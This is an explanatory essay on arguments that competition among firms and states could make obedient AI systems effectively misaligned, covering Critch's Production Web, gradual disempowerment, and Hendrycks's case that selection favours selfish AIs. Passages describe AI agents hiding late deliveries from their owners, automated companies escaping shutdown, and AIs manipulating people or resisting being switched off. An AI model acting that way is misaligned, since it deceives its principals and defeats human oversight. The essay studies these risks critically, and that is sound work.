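# How competition could turn obedient AI systems into effectively misaligned ones

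## What it means for obedient AI systems to become misaligned through competition

Most research on AI alignment aims to make an AI system try to do what the person or organisation instructing it intended. A separate argument assumes that this research succeeds. Many firms, armies and governments then own AI systems that do as they ask, and these owners compete with one another. Those who check their systems less and let them decide more gain an advantage over careful owners, who must do the same or lose ground. Some writers think that, even if nobody builds a disobedient system, this could continue until the systems' combined actions no longer serve people.

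In this literature, a *multipolar* world has many powerful AI systems, or many actors equipped with them, and none dominates. A system's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. *Oversight* means people checking, approving and correcting what a system does.

### Intent alignment and good outcomes

The argument depends on a narrow definition of alignment from the researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property *intent alignment* on the podcast AXRP (2021), where the stereotypical bad case was a system that aims for a future full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

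The definition covers motives but not knowledge or ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant who goes out to buy apples because they think H likes them is aligned, even though H prefers oranges. An aligned system can also misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano conceded that the definition was extremely imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear how to pin down what a person wants.

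That second gap matters a lot under competition. Suppose a board orders its AI to act faster because rivals have done so, though the board would much rather everyone slowed down. An AI that speeds up does what the board wants given what rivals are doing, but it also helps bring about an outcome the board does not want.

Intent alignment is a relation between one system and one principal. It does not determine whether the principal has decent goals, or what happens when thousands of principals get what they asked for at once. *Effective misalignment* means that AI activity as a whole works against human interests, whatever each system is trying to do.

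Multipolar dangers fall into three cases. With *competing aligned AIs*, each AI serves its principal, and the principals compete. A severe example would be a war between automated armies. With *uncoordinated misaligned AIs*, many systems pursue their own goals without acting together, and people may suffer mostly as bystanders. With *coordinating misaligned AIs*, such systems act together against people. The argument about competition starts with aligned AIs. Whether that world would turn into one of misaligned AIs is a further question.

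### The argument in six premises

Its proponents differ in emphasis, but the argument has roughly this form:

1. Several actors that own AI systems compete for money, customers or military advantage, and none of them can dictate to the rest.
2. Oversight costs speed or money.
3. An actor who reduces oversight therefore gains on those who keep it.
4. Rivals copy the change or lose ground, so that loosely overseen systems do a growing share of what gets done.
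5. Nothing stops the process before people lose the ability to reverse it.
6. The state in which the process ends harms people.

The first four premises describe a fairly ordinary process in which firms copy cheaper methods from one another, often to their customers' benefit. The alarming conclusion also requires the last two premises, and the disadvantage in premise 2 must be large enough. Oversight causes delays, but it also prevents losses. A manager who catches one ruinous order may save the firm as much as it loses through years of slow approvals. The argument therefore depends on the *overhead of alignment*, the net disadvantage an actor accepts by keeping its AI systems aligned and overseen. If this overhead is close to zero, careful actors barely fall behind and premise 3 has little force.

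Premise 6 is also ambiguous, because people can lose a competition in two ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished them in an early paper on the subject, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Beings who keep the activities that make life worthwhile might lose their resources to more efficient competitors and die out. Or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Bostrom considered the second outcome a disaster too, because the competitors would use up resources that could have gone to something better. A reader who cares mainly that people survive in comfort may disagree. Bostrom also allowed that efficient agents without any inner life could be a net benefit if they increased the world's total wealth, so a falling share alone does not show that the outcome is bad.

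The main positions differ in which premises they accept. The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts all six. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he emphasises premises 4 and 5, arguing that competitive pressure pushes the world in the same direction whoever carries out each step. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also accepts all six. He adds that *selection*, the process by which variants that win more money, computing power or copies become more common, would favour selfish AI systems.

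Christiano is the best-known defender of the reply that aligned AI lets careful owners keep up. Its defenders accept that actors compete and that oversight is a competitive disadvantage, but think the disadvantage is too small for premises 3 and 4 to matter much. Other critics dispute premise 4 for a different reason. People decide which AI systems to buy, train and copy, much as breeders decide which dogs to mate, and people want obedient ones. On this view, a system that slipped its owner's control would usually lose customers. Others dispute premise 5 because they expect laws or treaties to limit the competitive pressure.

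### Four places where drift can occur

Drift away from human interests can happen in the principals, in their instructions, in the systems' dispositions, or only in the combined result. An invented company, Norland Pumps, can illustrate the difference. It makes water pumps and uses an AI purchasing agent to find suppliers, bargain with them and draft orders. A manager signs every order, which takes half a day, and by then many good quotes have lapsed. A rival lets its agent commit at once and pays 3 per cent less for parts. Norland spends 40 million a year on parts, so waiting for signatures costs it about 1.2 million a year, and it drops the requirement. What goes wrong afterwards, if anything, depends on how Norland came to drop it and what its competitors do.

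Competition can change which principals an AI system obeys. Norland's founder cares how suppliers treat their workers and refuses to give up the signature. Margins shrink, and the founder sells to an investor who has no interest in the workers and abolishes the signature in the first week. The agent now obeys the investor, as it did the founder. Across an industry, owners who care less about people come to hold more of the property, and the AI systems obey them.

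In this version the founder stays but gradually instructs the agent to take over more decisions. The founder first lets it place small orders alone, then all orders, and then lets it choose new suppliers and rewrite the payment terms. The agent follows each instruction. The founder cares about the workers as much as before but sees only a monthly total, so that concern no longer affects any particular order.

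*The dispositions.* The software firm that supplies the agent retrains it every quarter on the deals that saved customers the most money. Since nobody at Norland reads the messages any more, versions that bluff suppliers and hide late deliveries from Norland score well, and the software firm copies them. After enough rounds, the agent is trying to produce good savings figures regardless of what Norland wants. It is no longer intent-aligned, although it still was after the company changed hands and after the founder delegated more.

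The system as a whole can become misaligned even if the founder's values stay the same, the instructions are sensible and the agent is perfectly obedient. Suppose twenty pump makers have stopped requiring a human signature, and their agents all find the same cheap foundries in one dry valley. The foundries expand and drain the aquifer that supplies a town. No owner asked for this and several would have paid to prevent it, but no single company's orders make much difference. A human buyer who had visited the valley might have raised the problem. Human buyers have drained plenty of aquifers too, though, so the case for blaming the missing signature depends on how fast and how uniformly the agents act.

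Evidence about one of these places can be almost useless for understanding another. For example, an experiment in which models learn to lie after training on sales is evidence about the models' dispositions, but not about whether careless owners buy out careful ones. The remedies also differ. Better alignment techniques would directly help with an agent that hides late deliveries, but they wouldn't help the town in the dry valley unless somebody also asked the agents to look out for it. They might even speed up delegation, because an owner will hand more over to an agent that reliably obeys.

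Misalignment can also come from more than one place at once. Critch quotes a case from the research group AI Impacts in which a business owner prospers by using an AI that doesn't share the owner's values: "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". Bob's indifference and the system's own goals both contribute to this outcome, which benefits Bob and the AI at everyone else's expense.

### Where the idea came from

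In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), a half-joking letter to a Christchurch newspaper, the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines were developing as plants and animals had, except that "subservience to the use of man" took the place of natural selection. People preserved and improved the useful machines, and in doing so were "creating our own successors". Butler expected these successors to be kind, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. But that dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and it was in people's interest to give them the means. Butler closed by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

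Both sides of the present dispute can find support in Butler's letter. Usefulness to people decides which machines spread, as those who rely on human choice maintain, but it also leads people to make the machines independent. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by the economists Lo and Zhao (2026), starts from Butler's remark about kindness and argues that it is too hasty. A *lineage*, a series of AI systems descended from one another through shared weights, code or design, can live on human resources without gaining anything by being good to people. If it does help them, rival lineages may share the benefit without contributing. In the paper's mathematical model, AI's dependence on humans protects people only under certain conditions, which greater AI autonomy can remove. The paper also credits J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin, who argued in 1991 that self-reproducing artificial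 life could evolve beyond human control and that people should shape its evolution early.

Bostrom's 2004 essay supplied most of the remaining steps, though it is mainly about uploads, copies of human minds running on computers. Under competitive pressure, uploads start to outsource their mental work. One rents an arithmetic module for the accounts, then a language module to put thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to make personal decisions. Those that prefer to do this work themselves lose ground. The process could end in a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. In a milder scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery.

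Markets might not prevent this even if everyone disliked it. Bostrom gave three reasons: the efficient agents could rob the others or bend legislation in their favour, the population's values could change over generations, and each person would leave it to others to preserve what they all value. A single country that protected worthwhile but unproductive activities would fall behind countries that did not, so selection would then act among countries. Bostrom concluded that if evolution did tend towards such an outcome, only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could change its course. Bostrom said that the essay did not predict the outcome.

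The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave this pattern its popular name, Moloch, in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He described a "multipolar trap" in which competitors pursuing the same goal can gain an advantage by sacrificing some other value. Those who do so prosper and the rest disappear, until the survivors are in about the same position as before but without the value they sacrificed. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, as Language Log noted in 2025 while tracing the title of a machine-learning paper, *Moloch's Bargain*. He doubted that authoritarian rule would solve the problem, since a constrained society would probably lose to unconstrained foreign ones. He hoped instead for a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to protect human values from competition, which is close to Bostrom's singleton.

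Bostrom and Alexander offered little that a government official could use to write rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) brought the idea closer to policy in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time divided AI dangers into misuse, where someone intends harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added *structural* risk, which arises from the conditions under which people build and use AI. They suggested that, as with an avalanche, asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

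Zwetsloot and Dafoe's chief example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. An oversensitive brake would have made the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and the engineers wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the project. The case supports premises 2 and 3 on a small scale, at least as far as the engineers' beliefs are concerned. It gives less support to premise 5, because regulators and courts can change the incentives inside a country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the problem was harder between states, because no common authority governs them. They quoted the American defence official Bob Work, who expected the United States to take up autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an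 advantage by "operating at machine speed".

Critch named Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk among the forerunners of RAAPs, along with Alexander's idea of an "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without people and gradually disregards their values. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) treats one sense of structural risk as essentially the same idea as Critch's. Critch said that a large and growing group of researchers studied such processes in technical terms, for instance by training many AI agents together and watching alliances form, but complained that the group included hardly any of the technical researchers who worried about AI causing human extinction.

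## The case that competition removes human control whoever takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch explains RAAPs with the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops at a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. Critch calls the process robust because disturbing one member does not change where the group ends up. Whoever is in front picks the route and the rest follow, but people change places as they go. The process is also agent-agnostic because the group arrives whoever leads. A RAAP has both properties, but a process can have one without the other. A company that survives every setback because of its stubborn founder is robust, but it may collapse when someone else takes over.

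Critch suspects that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not be enough to stop a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them compete. Similarly, it may be easier to keep one walker away from the restaurant by talking the whole group out of going than by making that person leave the others. A RAAP need not be harmful, and Critch supports a 2019 proposal by Clark and Hadfield for a market in regulatory solutions to AI risks, which he regards as a RAAP that would protect society.

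A weakness of the comparison is that the walkers all want dinner, while nobody in Critch's stories about AI wants the final outcome. Something other than a shared wish has to keep the process moving toward that outcome.

### Competitive pressure as a control loop

Critch's answer is competitive pressure, which he describes as a control loop. A control loop corrects departures from some state, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room cools. In a market, a firm that keeps or restores human approval loses orders until it automates or shrinks, and that loss is the correction. Nobody has to intend this, and Critch warns against treating the loop as an agent.

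If the loop is strong, the pressure to automate continues until automation has reached both managers and engineers, and it matters little which comes first. A forecaster could then predict that machines will replace people without knowing in what order.

Dependence on AI can also make each step harder to reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through a series of small decisions, each of which seems sensible because it saves time or money. Once AI-managed operations set the pace of business, other firms need more AI just to keep up.

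The strength of the loop depends on how much overhead alignment adds. Patents, loyal customers and regulation keep many slow firms in business, some for decades. Critch explains how the pressure would work, but he doesn't estimate the overhead, so he doesn't show that the pressure would overcome these obstacles.

### The Production Web

The main story in Critch's post is about a network of automated companies, the Production Web. In version 1a, it develops as follows:

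1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to sell "management assistants", which read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do nearly all of their work, including some of the settling of quarrels among staff.
2. Firms that keep human decision-makers fall behind. Others automate to avoid the same fate, and some replace even their chief executives.
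3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with one another, because they can negotiate quickly. Robotic factories join them. Together they can operate without input from any company outside the network. One of them builds software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management assistants, and within a few years most of the companies have let their last human workers go with generous payments.
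4. People enjoy a flood of cheap goods. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which deprives auditors of a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. The courts offer little help, since antitrust law looks for harm to consumers and prices are low.
5. People eventually agree that the companies are working against their long-term survival. By then the facilities are well defended and supply basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can't survive.

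In version 1b, automation starts with engineering. Companies sell coding assistants, firms use them to build negotiating software, and automated management comes later. In version 1c, the institutions that failed in 1a try to adapt. Some banks keep up with the companies' transactions by automating. Regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. But some countries loosen their rules to attract production-web companies, and those countries' output and exports boom. Stricter countries follow or lose significance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

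In a fast version, 1d, a company releases free bargaining software, and developers use it to build autonomous organisations that trade in a digital currency. In the second year, some of these organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

In all four versions, automation increases, human control decreases and people die out. Version 1c is the most useful for judging the argument because people notice the problem and respond. Their response fails because countries undercut one another, much as companies do. This can happen only if companies can move to countries with laxer rules and governments cannot agree on common ones.

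The stories show that the mechanism is coherent. Each step follows from the one before, no one has to act maliciously, and the sequence still makes sense if someone else acts first. The stories don't show that the mechanism would be robust in reality. A sceptic can test the restaurant walk by distracting a walker, but can't test the stories this way, because Critch wrote all four versions and gave them the same ending. He assumes that the pressure is strong and that attempts at correction fail.

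The Production Web is also an awkward example of harm from well-aligned AI, because its AI systems may not be trying to do what the companies' boards want. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which training tuned for productive business practices. This is partly why Christiano objected that the story relies on ordinary misalignment. The argument doesn't need this detail, since a board may tell an obedient AI to speed up only because rivals have. But its proponents would then have to explain why boards with obedient, intelligent advisers keep giving that order until the end of the story.

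### Two descriptions of the outcome

Critch describes the same catastrophe in two ways. In the *agent-focused* description, many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part but none chiefly responsible. The natural remedy is to give all of them strong preferences against pushing people aside. In the *agent-agnostic* description, competitive pressure to produce led to processes that gradually excluded people from control and then drove them to extinction. Here the remedy is to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

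Critch compares the two descriptions to chemistry and biology, which can both describe a human body. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary, and admits that nobody has worked out how much pressure is tolerable. For the pump makers whose suppliers drained a town's aquifer, the agent-focused remedy would be purchasing agents that watch for such damage and refuse to contribute to it. The agent-agnostic remedy might be a rule binding all twenty companies, so that none loses money by buying elsewhere.

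Critch applies the same reasoning to war. Two countries build AI systems that monitor each other's arsenals. In one version, the systems automatically retaliate with their full arsenals. In another, human officers watch the screens under public orders to do the same. In both versions, a system malfunctions and the result is a war that kills everyone. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but the countries would still deter each other by threatening annihilation. Putting a person in the loop changes little if that person always follows the order. But officers do sometimes disobey, so the two versions differ more than Critch suggests.

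### Why firms that need buyers might stop serving them

In the Production Web scenario, companies stop benefiting people. But a company that makes nothing people want should lose customers, and robots don't replace the people who buy consumer goods such as coffee.

Critch had co-written two other works that addressed this problem. ARCHES (2020), a survey of research directions by Critch and David Krueger, presented unemployment caused by automation as a slippery slope towards extinction. TASRA (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described a production web that had become a closed loop. Its companies had "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being" because they did not need people as workers or buyers.

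Alexander had already suggested how human buyers could become unnecessary. His essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes one company that uses steel to make mining robots, which it sells for money or cheap steel, and a second that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two can trade indefinitely without a human customer. Alexander also imagined automated investment funds that take people's money and return a profit without any human involvement, and wondered what would happen to an economy if "robot capitalists" owned the companies too.

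The steel loop is possible, but it's less clear why competition would produce it. The two companies have owners at the start, and an owner who receives no money from a company would normally sell or close it. A company also gains no advantage over its rivals by refusing to sell to people who can pay. The loop could last only if the owners had lost the power to intervene or had stopped paying attention.

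A less exotic answer is that people remain customers but become unimportant ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the American economy, and that labour has received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. People can buy what they want largely because employers want their work. If AI does the work instead, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers. The paper illustrates a simplified model in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages early on would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

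People could become a small share of the economy even while their spending grows. To take invented figures, suppose people's spending accounts for 70 per cent of an economy and grows by 3 per cent a year, while automated companies' purchases from one another account for the other 30 per cent and grow by 20 per cent a year. After twenty years people spend about 80 per cent more, but their share has fallen to around 10 per cent. Companies still serve them, but a landowner gets better offers from companies that want to build data centres than from companies that want to grow coffee.

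Kulveit and colleagues call this shrinking share *relative* disempowerment, and Bostrom also considered it a disaster. The disempowerment becomes *absolute* if automated companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people can no longer afford necessities. The invented figures leave out who owns the automated companies. If people do, they may still be able to spend much of the other 90 per cent.

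### Institutions that have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from the economy to culture and the state. They use "alignment" to mean how well an institution or an AI system satisfies what people want. People align institutions *explicitly* when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Institutions are also aligned *implicitly*, because they need human work and cooperation to function. They think the implicit kind is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it.

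A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats them badly enough may lose revenue or face a revolt, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd from their own towns. An obedient automated army would not refuse, so better alignment would weaken this check on the government. If taxes came mostly from AI companies' profits, the government would also have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. The paper's evidence is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can therefore neglect its citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, so other things must also keep governments responsive.

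Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now even harmful ideas have needed human carriers, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep an ideology going however much it harmed people.

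The paper's early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and later models learned from this text. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the actual harm was small. The case shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, though people also spread this one because they found it entertaining.

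Kulveit and colleagues give two main reasons why the state might fail to regulate companies, and voters might fail to correct the state. First, companies can also influence the state and voters. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape legislation and public attitudes, and automated companies can do the same as they grow richer. Second, a remedy in one part of society can shift the burden to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can buy food again, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them. The economy then serves people only as long as the state does, and the state is also under competitive pressure to automate.

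In this account, companies, governments and individuals only have to follow their own incentives for humans to lose control, even if AI systems never conspire, seek power or disobey. The same process might begin before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will probably first face competition from teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work fits human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still doing part of it.

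*Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture. It argues that culture shapes the values people govern by, so a distorted culture leads to bad politics, then to bad economic regulation, and then to faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. Its main example is that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only one reference, from 2014, which is weak support for such a large claim.

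*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* also criticizes the paper's starting point, questioning whether today's institutions serve people well enough to notice and correct their own drift. If they don't, measurements that treat the present as a healthy baseline will mislead. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not think institutions satisfy people completely or in every case. Given this concession, their description of the mechanism can still hold, but the size of the expected loss is harder to judge.

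### Whether ownership keeps people in control

Most published objections in 2025 concerned ownership. According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that people would own the AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz replied that many owners would deliberately make their systems autonomous because autonomous systems are more efficient, and that owners who refused would lose.

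In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson (2025) put the ownership objection more precisely. He argued that competition may well reward owners for letting AIs run their businesses without oversight, but not for giving the AIs the profits, so the owners could compete and still keep the money. If AI systems earned wages, competition among cheaply copied systems might push those wages down to subsistence, or governments could tax them heavily. Davidson therefore expects wealth to become extremely concentrated among people who own capital, but he doesn't expect all of humanity to lose it.

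This is a serious problem for the argument as Mowshowitz states it, because people can give up daily control and still keep the proceeds. A pensioner, for example, can leave a fund manager alone for years and still collect the pension. Commenters on the LessWrong post about *Gradual Disempowerment* made the same point. One asked how the shareholders lost their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning votes by promising to feed people instead of building statues to AI gods. The commenter asked for a story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible and no human ended up with power.

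In a reply beneath Davidson's post, Kulveit argued that ownership is less secure than it looks. Property rights, taxes and benefits all depend on a state that enforces them. People who live on capital or benefits therefore depend more on the state, whose loyalty is itself in doubt. Formal power can also outlast real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King no longer decides how to spend it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those precedents in mind. The history supports Kulveit's claim that a title can become empty, but it also suggests that people who hold power notice when they are losing it and fight to keep it.

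Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about whom AI systems would obey. Davidson asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power to machines that obey them. Kulveit thinks this misdescribes large organisations, whose nominal heads often serve the institution more than they direct it. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, people will end up approving decisions they do not really make. If the systems serve the president personally, the country moves from a republic towards a dictatorship, and citizens and officials would resist. Davidson asks in return why officeholders would not foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals.

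Kulveit locates the problem in the principals, one of the four places where drift can occur. A system may perfectly obey a ministry or corporation that has stopped serving anyone in particular. One of the paper's authors gave an example in the LessWrong discussion. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI with muddled directives, factions compete to rewrite them, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently marginalised. The example is concrete and fairly plausible, but it is also close to the concentration of power that critics expect, since some people presumably benefit from that structure.

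Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger reply to Davidson on culture. Davidson expects people who still have money to choose culture that is good for them, and others to imitate those who flourish. But culture also shapes what people want to buy. Kulveit's example was that anonymous accounts with very little money can influence Elon Musk's opinions. If machines produce most of what people read and hear, owners may freely choose to use their wealth to support the handover. Davidson answered that people would own the machines that produce the culture.

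### Whether people would see it coming

If owners stay in charge and can ask an intelligent, truthful adviser where things are heading, they have good reason to stop. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking an agreement. Davidson thinks cooperation should be fairly easy under these conditions. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

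Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a much higher estimate in 2024. He put the chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to their extinction at 50 per cent, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. Neither figure comes from a calculation, and Critch's also covers worlds in which alignment fails. The figures are mainly useful as evidence of how much informed people can disagree about the same mechanism.

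Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of executives and officials who would have to agree. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that is truthful about the handover. People adopt ideologies that make the handover seem good, or at least inevitable. Nobody expects to die, so leaders have only weak selfish reasons to act. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still doubted that market incentives would block every warning. In most of this story the AI systems are somewhat misaligned from the start. When he assumed that alignment was solved, he had to rely mainly on companies choosing not to sell truthful systems they could have built.

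Advice can also fail to help if only some people take it. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant imagined a race to reduce oversight that continues because only half the decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty, while the other half think the treaty is stupid. Another participant replied that aligned AI representatives could protect people's share of power even without an agreement, and that a group that ignored good advice would weaken only itself. This argument works better for keeping one's own wealth than for preventing a harm that any large group can cause alone. One of the paper's authors accepted that much depends on how hard it is to coordinate, and thought that people might knowingly get into a harmful situation that is hard to escape.

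Some critics doubt that handing decisions to AI is a loss. Davidson points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned AI could give them more effective control over what happens to them. A patient who lets a surgeon operate hasn't lost control in any important sense. But a patient can usually change surgeons, and the argument about competition largely concerns whether people would keep that option with AI.

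Davidson's last main objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a similar argument from the history of technology in *Why do we need social singularity?* He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, in which automation leads to more automation while the public does nothing. Workers have organised against disruptive machinery before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers, many of them highly skilled, may be better able to organise than the textile workers were.

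The examples show that people resist, but not that resistance works. Jedlička concedes that early machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. Kulveit and colleagues also expect automated surveillance and policing to make protest less effective, so resistance would have to come before governments had those tools. Jedlička is right, though, that their paper discusses the possibility of serious conflict only briefly, and a strike that raises the cost of automation would change the incentives the whole argument depends on.

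He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protection for workers and stricter AI laws than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control both the use of AI and what people say about it. Jedlička thinks these differences make a single worldwide slide into disempowerment unlikely. In version 1c of the Production Web, countries start with the same differences, but those with loose rules grow so fast that the others have to copy them. Jedlička's expectation holds only if a strict country can accept slower growth without losing its companies or its security.

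## The case that selection among AI systems favours selfish ones

In Critch's argument, competition pushes people and companies to hand more and more work to AI systems, whose behaviour could stay the same throughout. Dan Hendrycks thinks competition would also change the systems themselves. Firms copy the AI systems that perform best, which may spread traits that no owner asked for. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that these traits will tend to include deceiving people and seeking power.

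Norland Pumps ran into this problem when its software supplier kept copying the purchasing agents with the best savings figures and ended up with agents that bluffed. Hendrycks's general case requires both that natural selection acts on AI systems and that it favours traits harmful to people. The first claim is much easier to defend, and it could be true even if the second were false.

### Lewontin's three conditions

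The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out what a population needs in order to evolve by natural selection:

1. *Variation.* Individuals differ in their traits.
2. *Heredity.* Later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from. Hendrycks calls this retention.
3. *Differential fitness.* Some variants spread faster than others. A variant's *fitness* is the rate at which it multiplies or gains resources relative to its rivals.

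These conditions don't depend on genes, and neither does the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait's frequency changes, so Hendrycks applies them to products as well as organisms. Web browsers varied, each version resembled the last, and users abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome because Explorer was slow and often failed to display pages. Microsoft eventually built a new browser on the same technology as Chrome.

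AI systems meet the conditions in much the same way. They vary because armies, companies and private users want different things, and because a group of specialised systems often outperforms a single general one. Buyers also set different limits. One company may tell its AI not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one may tell it only to avoid getting caught. Heredity requires only some resemblance between one generation and the next. Developers usually modify an existing model, and even those who train a new one from scratch reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. Fitness differs because customers adopt some systems widely and ignore others, and because companies imitate whatever sells.

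Hendrycks has good grounds for saying that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who rejects Hendrycks's conclusion, agrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that even AI systems bred under human control meet them. But almost any line of products meets these conditions, so meeting them doesn't show that selection will favour selfish systems. Competition among web browsers, for example, mostly favoured the ones that worked.

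Lewontin's conditions don't determine whether selection favours harmful traits, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose one purchasing agent in a hundred bluffs suppliers, and bluffing agents spread 10 per cent faster than honest ones with each round of retraining. The bluffers will be in the majority after about 49 rounds. That takes twelve years if the software firm retrains its agents every quarter, but less than a year if it retrains them every week. Hendrycks expects AI systems to go through generations far more quickly than this, so he thinks selection could reshape them within a short time. But if customers prefer honest agents and these spread 10 per cent faster, the bluffers die out. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so Hendrycks has to give some further reason why harmful traits would have the higher fitness.

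### What Hendrycks means by selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an organism or AI system spread its own kind, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour need not be intentional. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow may eat the ant and become infected. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. Neither animal is trying to maximise its descendants, but a gene that made lions care for every cub would have left fewer copies of itself.

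Hendrycks says that when an AI takes over a task and leaves someone without a job, it is often behaving selfishly without intending to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives another example. An AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less understandable AIs has behaved selfishly, because people lose some control over the new systems' internal workings.

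Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is so broad that it includes the washing machine, which spread by replacing people who washed clothes for a living. An AI can also put a clerk out of work while trying to do exactly what its owner wants, so evidence that automation is spreading isn't evidence that disobedient systems are spreading. In his introduction, Hendrycks says that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, then restates this as their having "no motivation to cooperate with humans". That is a much stronger claim about what the systems want, and he needs a separate argument for it.

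### From competition to deception and power

He gives one as a story, which he calls speculative. It begins much like the Production Web, with companies automating to keep up with their rivals. Human supervisors check the results carefully at first, but after months or years without a serious mistake, they save time by no longer checking. Instructions become vaguer. A company that used to describe each advertisement in detail now asks for a campaign like the last successful one. So that the AI can carry out such broad tasks, the company gives it access to bank accounts, authority over other AIs, and the power to hire and fire employees.

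Hendrycks then adds selection among the systems to the argument. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it. The less constrained AI may rarely break the law, but it gains an advantage whenever doing so is profitable and safe. These advantages add up, and companies copy it. For the same reason, systems that can manipulate people should do better than systems that can't, and systems that acquire influence should do better still. An AI that is hard to switch off also lasts longer. It might persuade its owners that an off-switch makes it unreliable, or become so entangled with a power grid or financial system that nobody dares to switch it off.

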